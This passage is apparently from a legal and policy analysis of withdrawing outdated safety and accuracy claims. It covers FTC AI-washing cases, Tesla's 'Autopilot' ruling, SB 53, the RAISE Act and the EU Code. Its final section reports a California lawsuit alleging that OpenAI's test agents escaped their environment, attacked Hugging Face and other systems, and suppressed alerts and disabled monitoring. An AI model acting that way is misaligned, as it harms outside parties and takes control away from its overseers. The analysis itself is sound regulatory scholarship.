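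The federal appeals court in Chicago declined to recognise a duty to update in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), but the one in Philadelphia was more receptive in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997). Quaker had told investors to expect a debt ratio in the upper 60s per cent while it was negotiating to buy the drinks company Snapple, a purchase that would push the ratio to about 80%. The court held that a jury could find Quaker should have updated its guidance. A good revocation condition needs the two things present in Quaker's case, a specific claim and an identifiable event that makes it obsolete.

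The Supreme Court has since made silence safer for companies. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks for a high-sulphur fuel oil and did not tell investors how a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel might affect its business. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake commits a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

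The Court did not decide whether companies have a duty to update. A developer that left an outdated safety claim on its website could argue that its silence was a pure omission, while investors would argue that the claim had become a half-truth. The law is stricter about registration statements like the one Anthropic filed, where leaving out a required fact can itself make a company liable. But courts judge a registration statement by what was true when it took effect, so it can also become outdated.

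### What the programme did to advertising

The FTC at first hoped that making companies' evidence public would be enough. In 1971 and 1972 it demanded substantiation from 148 companies, including makers of cars, hearing aids and pet food. It expected consumers to read the documents and competitors to challenge weak claims. Papers in the FTC's 1984 conference volume report that neither happened to any great extent, largely because the material was too technical. The FTC's own staff could not evaluate much of it. The same could happen to a developer that publishes a long system card, which is a reason to attach a short, checkable condition to each claim.

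Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney, two economists writing in the volume, suspected that the rule favoured large companies, because a test costs the same however many units the company sells. They followed the shares of 54 leading advertisers from the announcement of the Pfizer case to the decision 28 months later. The shares gained about 0.9% a month more than market movements would predict, or roughly 25% in total. But the evidence is thin. The result is significant at the usual 5% level only because they tested for an effect in one direction. Shares in large consumer companies were also booming in those years, and the market index they used weighted small and large companies equally.

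Keith Leffler and Raymond Sauer looked for effects on advertising agencies and found almost none. In a sample of 136 accounts over ten years, clients changed agencies 28 times before the programme and 40 times after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Howard Beales, then an FTC official, pointed out that even a real gain for large companies would not show that the programme was harmful, because the companies that advertised most would benefit most if people trusted advertisements more.

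Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, returned to the subject with broader measures, examining how heavily companies advertised, which media they used, how the wealth of media companies changed, and how new entrants fared. If buyers trust advertisements more, advertising is worth more to companies, and newcomers should gain most because they have no reputation to rely on. Sauer and Leffler concluded that the programme had probably made advertising more credible. This is encouraging for revocable claims because it suggests that rules about evidence can help honest companies to be believed. But credible advertisements are not necessarily accurate. The programme also combined a new legal standard with tougher enforcement, so the enforcement may have caused the improvement.

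Enforcement didn't last. By Leffler and Sauer's earlier count, the FTC brought 101 substantiation cases between 1968 and 1982, nearly half of them in 1974–76 and only two in 1982. The advertising industry's own watchdog kept finding about 45 unacceptable advertisements a year, so the decline wasn't simply due to better compliance. Penalties were also mild. First-time violators usually received an order to stop, with fines only if they disobeyed. In *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, Higgins and McChesney discuss the finding that a company's share price does not suffer when the FTC announces an investigation and a settlement together. They suggest that many of the challenged claims did not matter to consumers in the first place.

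In April 2023 the FTC sent nearly 700 marketers a notice about substantiation, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Such a notice makes it easier to fine a company that later breaks the rule, because the company can't claim ignorance. The FTC has also applied the substantiation doctrine to AI products, including Workado's detector of AI-written text and Evolv's security scanners.

A court ruling in March 2026 made enforcement harder in part of the country. Kelley Drye's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FTC's Cease-and-Desist Order Against Intuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court barred the FTC from trying deceptive-advertising cases before its own judges and required it to bring them in federal court. Covington's *Fifth Circuit Holds That the FTC Cannot Use Administrative Adjudication* (2026) explains that the ruling binds only the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi)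 and concerns deception rather than unfairness. Since the Commission decided Pfizer on grounds of unfairness, it may try bringing cases before its own judges on that ground, although Covington expects companies to challenge those too.

Private lawsuits don't fill the gap. *The Prior Substantiation Doctrine* describes class actions in which consumers argue that a claim is false under state law simply because the company had no evidence for it. A California appeals court rejected that argument in 2003, holding that private plaintiffs must prove the claim false and that only public authorities can demand the company's evidence. A parent in California who suspects that a company has no evidence for calling its chatbot "safe for teenagers" would therefore have to prove that the chatbot is unsafe.

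## What AI-washing enforcement makes companies withdraw

If parents can't demand a company's evidence, a public authority has to do it for them. American authorities have done so mostly in cases of AI washing, which means making false, exaggerated or unsupported claims about what a product's AI does or how well it works. When a case succeeds, the company has to stop making the claim and sometimes has to write to its customers. But this happens only after officials have noticed the claim, investigated it, and won or negotiated an order.

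### Thirteen cases, three of them about accuracy or safety

The FTC began its campaign in September 2024 with Operation AI Comply, a set of five cases that it announced on the same day. By May 2026 it had filed thirteen AI-washing cases, by the count in DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), and at the end of August Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) still gave the same number. Neither law firm lists the thirteen. Published summaries name twelve, and the other is probably the FTC's December 2024 case against IntelliVision, which had advertised facial-recognition software free of racial and gender bias. They fall into these groups:

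| Subject of the case | Companies |
|---|---|
| How much money customers would make | Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings, FBA Machine, Click Profit, Growth Cave, Air AI |
| Accuracy or safety | Workado, Evolv, IntelliVision |
| Other claims about how well a product works | DoNotPay, accessiBe |
| A tool that did not exist | Cox Media Group |
| What customers might do with a tool | Rytr |

Three of the thirteen concern accuracy or safety, or five counting DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" and accessiBe's software for making websites accessible. Only Evolv's case was about physical danger. None of the companies trains frontier models.

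The large sums were in the cases about earnings claims. According to Everything PR's *What Is Operation AI Comply?*, the judgments against Growth Cave came to about $48.6 million, partly suspended because the defendants couldn't pay. CFO Dive reports that Air AI's customers lost roughly $19 million and that its operators will pay $50,000. Workado and Evolv paid nothing, so the orders mainly affected what they could say.

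No revocation condition would have helped with some of these claims, because a company that invents a product could just as easily invent the monthly test results the condition relies on. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms told small businesses that an AI tool called "Active Listening" would pick up relevant conversations through people's devices and use them to target advertisements. The FTC alleged that the companies collected no voice data and instead resold email lists bought from data brokers. In August 2026, the agency finalized orders requiring them to pay $930,000 (FTC, 2026).

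### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's tool used a free model from the internet that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado did no training of its own. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and had published test results for academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. Workado advertised the accuracy figure for academic text. It never tested the tool on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted, or on text from the other AI models it named in its advertisements.

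On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students measured was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the passages that an AI had written. When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the tool's accuracy, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That was too harsh. If a test has equal numbers of human and AI texts, its accuracy is the average of the success rates on each. Let *h* be the share of human texts that the model correctly passes. Then

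(53.2% + *h*) / 2 = 74.5%, which gives *h* = 95.8%

On these figures, the model would wrongly flag about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half. (The two published numbers may come from different tests, in which case *h* would be different.) The model was still a poor tool. If an agency checked 100 articles, ten of them written by an AI, it would catch about five of the ten and wrongly accuse about four honest writers.

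The students had published the figures that undermined the claim alongside the one Workado borrowed, so nobody needed a new experiment to discover the problem.

The FTC says the advertisements ran from at least November 2022 to about 21 June 2024. The 98% figure probably first appeared after November 2022, because ChatGPT came out only on the last day of that month and the earliest screenshot in the complaint is from October 2023. Workado had dropped the claim ten months before the FTC announced a settlement in April 2025, and fourteen months before the final order. It is unclear whether the investigation prompted Workado to drop it.

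The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, mostly governs Workado's future claims. The company may advertise how well an AI detector works only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it first makes the claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter". The evidence must also be sufficient in "timeliness". For Workado alone, these terms settle whether an old web page needs current evidence, which the general law leaves open.

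Workado also has to keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data match how customers use the product, and a record of how it avoided testing a model on its own training text. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any test or customer complaint that calls the claim into question. These records would be very useful to anyone deciding whether a claim still holds, but Workado has to show them only to the FTC, within ten days of a written request.

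The order gave Workado 180 days to email everyone who had subscribed to the detector, in words set by the FTC. In the email, Workado explains that it claimed 98% accuracy, that the FTC says it "didn't have proof", and that it has stopped making the claim. The email leaves out the 74.5% and 53.2% figures. It ends with the hope that customers will use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". Nothing goes to people who had used the free version or to writers whose clients rejected their work because of the tool.

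Workado must report on these emails every year under penalty of perjury. It must also send the FTC a sworn account of its compliance one year after the order and annually for three more years. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of the detector. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the tool's accuracy on its website and tell customers they could cancel. The FTC refused, saying that the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence already gave enough protection. It seems to have considered requiring more at one stage. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) says that Workado must post a statement of the evidence on the product's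 web page within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although one of its definitions still refers to it. Customers could have learned from that statement that a 98% figure came from tests on research abstracts.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and software to detect weapons. According to the FTC, it claimed that its Express scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. Schools made up half of its business, and more than 800 schools had the scanners.

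In October 2022 a seven-inch knife got past a scanner at a school in New York, and someone used it to stab a student. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate doubled to 50%. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's court filing, reports that a scanner missed an off-duty police officer's gun but went off at a student's lunchbox. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* cites an investigation by the broadcaster NBC 5, which found that scanners gave more than 85,000 false alarms over laptops and detected five knives between August 2023 and April 2024. To calculate error rates from those counts, we would also need to know how many people walked through and how many knives the scanners missed.

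Making any weapons scanner more sensitive reduces missed weapons but increases false alarms. Evolv might have been able to keep its promise about either one at some setting, but the FTC alleged that it couldn't keep both at the same setting. A test of the claim would therefore have to measure both error rates at the same sensitivity.

Evolv advertised a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). If a revocation rule had relied on that centre for its check, the condition for revoking the claim might never have been met, even if many knives got through.

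The company settled without admitting or denying the charges, and a judge approved the order on 5 December 2024. The order bans Evolv from making claims on ten subjects, including detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs and test results, unless it has adequate evidence. Evolv said the case was about "historical marketing materials" and that its technology worked, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

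The order also let some schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years. The terms are in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). A school or district qualified if it had signed up between April 2022 and June 2023, unless it had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after 45 days of use. Presumably the FTC thought the excluded customers had relied on their own experience rather than the advertising. Evolv had to email eligible customers within a week, with a link to a one-step cancellation form, and post a letter to anyone who didn't seem to have opened the email. Customers then had 60 days to decide.

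The notice explained in detail how schools could cancel but gave almost no information about why they might want to. It said that the FTC considered some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading, without listing those claims or mentioning missed knives.

### Why only five schools cancelled

Five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, according to Evolv (2025). They had 24 of the group's 237 scanners, worth about $445,000 a year to the company, and all asked to keep them until the end of the school year. Four other customers took more scanners. Evolv announced that 92% had chosen to stay, but this counted schools that ignored the notice. The company reported the end of the cancellation period on 31 March 2025, more than 100 days after the emails were due, so some schools probably had to be sent the letter by post.

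Many users were evidently satisfied. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that the safety director of a school district in Madera said the FTC's findings meant nothing to his staff "because we work with Evolv every day". Working with a scanner every day gives staff good evidence about queues and false alarms but much weaker evidence about missed weapons, because they won't learn that a knife got through unless someone finds it or uses it.

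Cancelling would also have saved less than it might seem. Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for the staff who run the scanners, so the equipment accounts for only about a fifth of the yearly cost. A school that went back to metal detectors would still need the staff. For these reasons, the low number of cancellations doesn't show that the scanners worked or that schools would ignore a better notice.

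The two Republican commissioners disagreed about whether the FTC could offer this remedy. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court had held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the basis for the Evolv case, permits injunctions against present or future violations but not repayment for past ones. Ferguson thought that the right to cancel, which included no refund of what schools had already paid, was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority, but inside it. He reasoned that Evolv was still holding schools to contracts it had allegedly won by deception, and that the order only stopped it from doing so in future.

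Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, supported the settlement except for the part that excused schools from payments they had agreed to make. In her view, this rewrote the contracts and amounted to a refund. Congress had allowed courts to alter contracts under Section 19(b) of the Act but had left that power out of Section 13(b). She asked whether Ferguson's reasoning would also let the FTC undo a driver's purchase of an extended car warranty because the dealer had misdescribed it.

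Evolv settled, so no court had to decide between them. A vendor and a school could avoid the question by including in their original contract a right to cancel if a stated safety claim no longer holds.

### Statements to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' personal data to pick investments, but it did not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The two firms paid a combined $400,000. According to the SEC, Delphia admitted to the agency's examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using the data, but the admission did not automatically end the claim, which Delphia kept making until 2023.

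In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI voice system for drive-through orders. Presto had said the system removed the need for human order-takers, although workers abroad were handling most of the orders. This hidden human work undermined Presto's claim, much as investors said it did Cruise's. Presto paid no penalty. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the SEC's technology unit now treats false statements about AI as a priority.

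### Tesla's "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles didn't require Cruise to retract anything when it suspended the company's permits, but it made the penalty against Tesla depend on Tesla's claim.

Tesla's driver-assistance system needs a person to supervise it. From May 2021 its website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In November 2023 the DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. Tesla then changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" but kept "Autopilot".

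After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 (Electrek, 2026). The defence failed, but it suggests that a claim can stand for years after the responsible authority learns of it.

The California DMV announced its final decision on 16 December 2025 in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It accepted the judge's findings but did not suspend Tesla's manufacturing licence, and it gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" before it would suspend the licence to sell. (Bloomberg's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported 90 days.) On 17 February 2026, the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026)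 that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing, and it dropped the suspension.

This is the closest any of these authorities came to a revocation rule. Tesla knew what it had to withdraw, by when, and what would happen if it didn't, and it removed the word from its California marketing within 63 days. But the DMV set those terms four and a half years after the advertisements at issue began. The terms also applied only in California, and the department announced no requirement that Tesla write to people who had already bought a car.

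### How long the claims stood

| | Workado | Evolv | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 98% accurate at telling AI text from human text | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" |
| What showed it false | Published tests by the students who built the model | A missed knife and other failures in schools, and false alarms of up to 50% | The system needs a driver's supervision |
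| Time from claim to order | 23 to 33 months | At least 32 months | 55 months |
| What the company withdrew | The accuracy figure, 14 months before the order | Unsupported claims about detection, false alarms, speed and cost | "Full Self-Driving Capability" after the accusations, and "Autopilot" after the decision |
| Whom it had to tell | Paying subscribers | 65 school customers | No individual buyers |

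For Evolv, the time starts in April 2022, when the sales covered by the right to cancel began, but the claims may be older. The three cases are also not a fair sample of false claims, since they include only claims that an authority noticed and pursued.

Customers waited longer than the table suggests. Someone who subscribed to Workado's detector in September 2023, when the paid version began, might not have received the email until February 2026, about 29 months later and a year and a half after sales of the subscription ended.

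Competitors can sometimes move faster. Under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, a company can sue a rival whose false advertising harms its business. Troutman Pepper Locke explains that a court can order the rival to pull the advertisement before the trial, and that if the claim is literally false, the court presumes it deceived customers. Another maker of AI detectors could have run Workado's tool on a few hundred blog posts and taken the results to court. Rivals have the skill and a reason to test each other's claims, but they also have a reason to keep quiet if their own figures would fail the same test.

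### The AI Action Plan and the Rytr order

FTC orders usually last 20 years, but the agency can reopen them. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its investigations and all its final orders, and to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC, on its own initiative, cancelled its order against Rytr, one of the original Operation AI Comply cases. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found only one or two other examples of the agency doing this in two decades.

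Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the FTC complained that the tool could produce thousands of detailed, genuine-looking customer reviews from very little input, and its order banned Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews. Ferguson dissented, and after he became chairman, the agency adopted his view that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

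The reversal is little evidence of how the FTC treats false safety claims, because the agency had not accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. The FTC made the Workado order final a month after the Action Plan appeared, and it has since settled with Growth Cave, Air AI and Cox Media Group. *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (DLA Piper, 2026) quotes Ferguson as finding AI companies' claims "not infrequently" to be "wildly inaccurate". Still, the same few officials decide which claims to pursue and which orders to keep, and their successors can decide differently. A published condition with an outside checker would depend less on who runs the agency, provided the company couldn't quietly rewrite it.

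### Where enforcement and revocation differ

In every case here where the authority challenged a company's claim, it alleged that the claim was false or unsupported from the start. None of the cases involved a claim that had good evidence at first but later lost that support. A revocation rule is meant for that situation, and these cases don't show how quickly an authority would notice it.

Enforcement can do several things that a revocation rule can't. It reaches companies that never agreed to any condition, which would include nearly all of the thirteen. An authority can demand internal documents, such as drafts of a test report the vendor helped edit. It can get money for customers, at least when the company has money left and agrees to settle, and it can control what the company says about its next product as well as its last one.

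A revocation rule would have changed Workado's position before anyone investigated. Suppose the company had promised, next to the 98% figure, to remove it if any public test on marketing text came in below 95%. The students' 74.5% on non-academic text would have cast doubt on the claim, and a single test on blog posts would probably have triggered the removal. More likely, someone drafting the condition would have looked up the students' results and written "98% on research abstracts", which was true but would have sold few subscriptions to marketers. But Workado hadn't checked where the 98% came from, so it probably wouldn't have volunteered a condition either.

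FTC enforcement and published withdrawal conditions would work best together. To show that Workado's claim was deceptive, the FTC had to establish what the advertisement implied, what evidence the company held and whether that evidence fitted the way customers used the tool. If a company publishes a condition for withdrawing a claim, an independent tester reports that the condition has been met, and the claim is still on the website a month later, the FTC has a much simpler case. It can charge the company with breaking its promise to take the claim down, without having to prove how accurate the product is.

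## Legal duties on frontier developers' safety statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and has banned misleading statements about severe risks. The state can fine a developer that breaks its published framework. New York has passed a similar law. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must revise their safety reasoning when it no longer holds, which is the closest of these duties to a revocation condition.

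### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evading control, so the law does not cover a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice.

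A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of outside evaluators, but the law lets the developer decide the content of all three. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as this summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

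No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so a company could still break the law if its executive sincerely believed a claim but never looked at the test results. In that respect, the exception resembles the reasonable-basis doctrine in advertising.

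The exception seems to depend on what the company knew when it spoke. Suppose a developer writes in March that its model cannot evade monitoring, and in August its staff discover that it can. The March statement probably remains lawful if it was reasonable at the time. Repeating it in September would be a new statement that would be hard to defend. Neither SB 53 nor the general law on advertising settles whether keeping the March document online counts as repeating it.

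Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under it.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a duty to have outside auditors check every year, from 2030, whether a developer was following its own safety protocols. The enacted law has no such duty. The attorney general therefore has to learn of violations from subpoenas, outside critics or employees. Staff who work on the risk of critical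 safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the office will publish only anonymised annual totals. The state might therefore learn within about two weeks that a developer's public claim had failed, without the people relying on that claim being told.

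A developer could make a revocation rule enforceable under SB 53 by writing it into its framework, promising, for example, to remove a stated claim within five days of a failed test. If it then left the claim up, it would be violating its framework, and the attorney general, like the FTC, wouldn't have to prove the claim false. The good-faith exception wouldn't protect the company, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to comply. But no developer has to include such a rule, and one that did could later delete it by publishing a justification.

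### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had followed its framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning OpenAI treated it as capable enough to help cause serious harm.

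Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports an objection from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. The group reads OpenAI's framework as requiring special safeguards for any model in that category, to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, which would mean it had broken its own framework and therefore California law.

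OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so could be released without the safeguards.

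OpenAI's reading leaves more to the company's own judgment than the Midas Project's does. The Midas Project held that the high cybersecurity rating, which OpenAI had already given the model, was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI held that the safeguards also required a finding of long-range autonomy, for which it acknowledged having no definitive test. It relied instead on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked this ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

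Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That criticism holds on either reading, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have reworded it at any time. Instead, it published its interpretation together with the model that the interpretation excused.

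The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and the dispute has led to no known ruling or penalty. A court would have had to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 doesn't specify which side an ambiguous term should favor. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A revocation rule could require the same reading of a company's conditions, which would give companies a reason to write them clearly.

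### New York's RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, bans materially false or misleading statements, and lets only the attorney general sue to enforce it.

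New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation in New York can cost up to $3 million. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Its permanent staff could compare what a company publishes with the incidents it reports, whereas California's attorney general has to open an investigation first. Neither state explicitly requires a company to withdraw a statement that was reasonable when the company made it.

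### The EU's duty to update

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with outdated reasoning. It is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model that might pose large-scale risks. The report must explain why the developer considers those risks acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer has to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe that the justification" has been "materially undermined". The Code gives examples:

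- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's abilities have changed materially, perhaps through further training or access to new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the tests behind the report.

If a developer plans a model change that requires updating its report, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem to update the report. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

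Much of this matches the four parts of a revocable claim. The statement serves as the justification, and the developer names the conditions in advance. The general trigger also covers problems that nobody listed, but it is easier to argue about than a fixed list, since a company and its critics could disagree over whether an incident "materially" undermined the justification.

The Code is weaker on who checks whether a safety argument still holds and on what happens when it doesn't. The developer decides whether it has reasonable grounds for an update, although the AI Office can ask for information and run its own evaluations. An update also need not withdraw any earlier claim. Suppose a developer argues that its model is too weak to help a novice make a weapon, and a new prompting method then shows that the model can help. The developer could meet its duty by arguing, in a new report to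 the AI Office, that its filters make the risk acceptable. Readers of the original system card might never learn that the first argument had failed, because the Code calls for a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

To turn the duty into a revocation rule, the developer would also have to publish the listed conditions beside the public claim. If one of them occurred, it would have to mark the claim as suspended from that day until the new report was ready. Developers might object that publishing some conditions would show attackers where a model is weak, so they would have to keep those confidential.

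| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence for an earlier statement fails | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Update the model report |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
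| Who can enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the company announced the incident. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how safely it tested its models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

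According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. It had also described robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. Bonta alleges several facts against these assurances:

- OpenAI removed or left out the safeguards of its public models when it tested experimental ones.
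- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.
- It learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.
- Its agents also attacked other outside systems and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own.
- It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

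Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, including the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

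We can't tell how many of the 80 incidents were serious without knowing how OpenAI defined a loss of control or how many tests it ran. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents. But if OpenAI really learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from its victim, that alone would be strong evidence against the claim of constant oversight.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a process for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. These points concern OpenAI's conduct after the attack and whether the problem is common in the industry, but they don't rebut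 the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading.

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53, although a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the conduct he considers risky, and impose civil penalties, which Headwaters Wire puts at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. But courts can count many violations under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

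OpenAI might argue that some of the assurances are puffery. "Appropriate safeguards" is vague, and perhaps "robust monitoring" is too. "Constant oversight" is closer to a factual claim. The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, so the strength of this defense will depend largely on OpenAI's exact words and where it published them.

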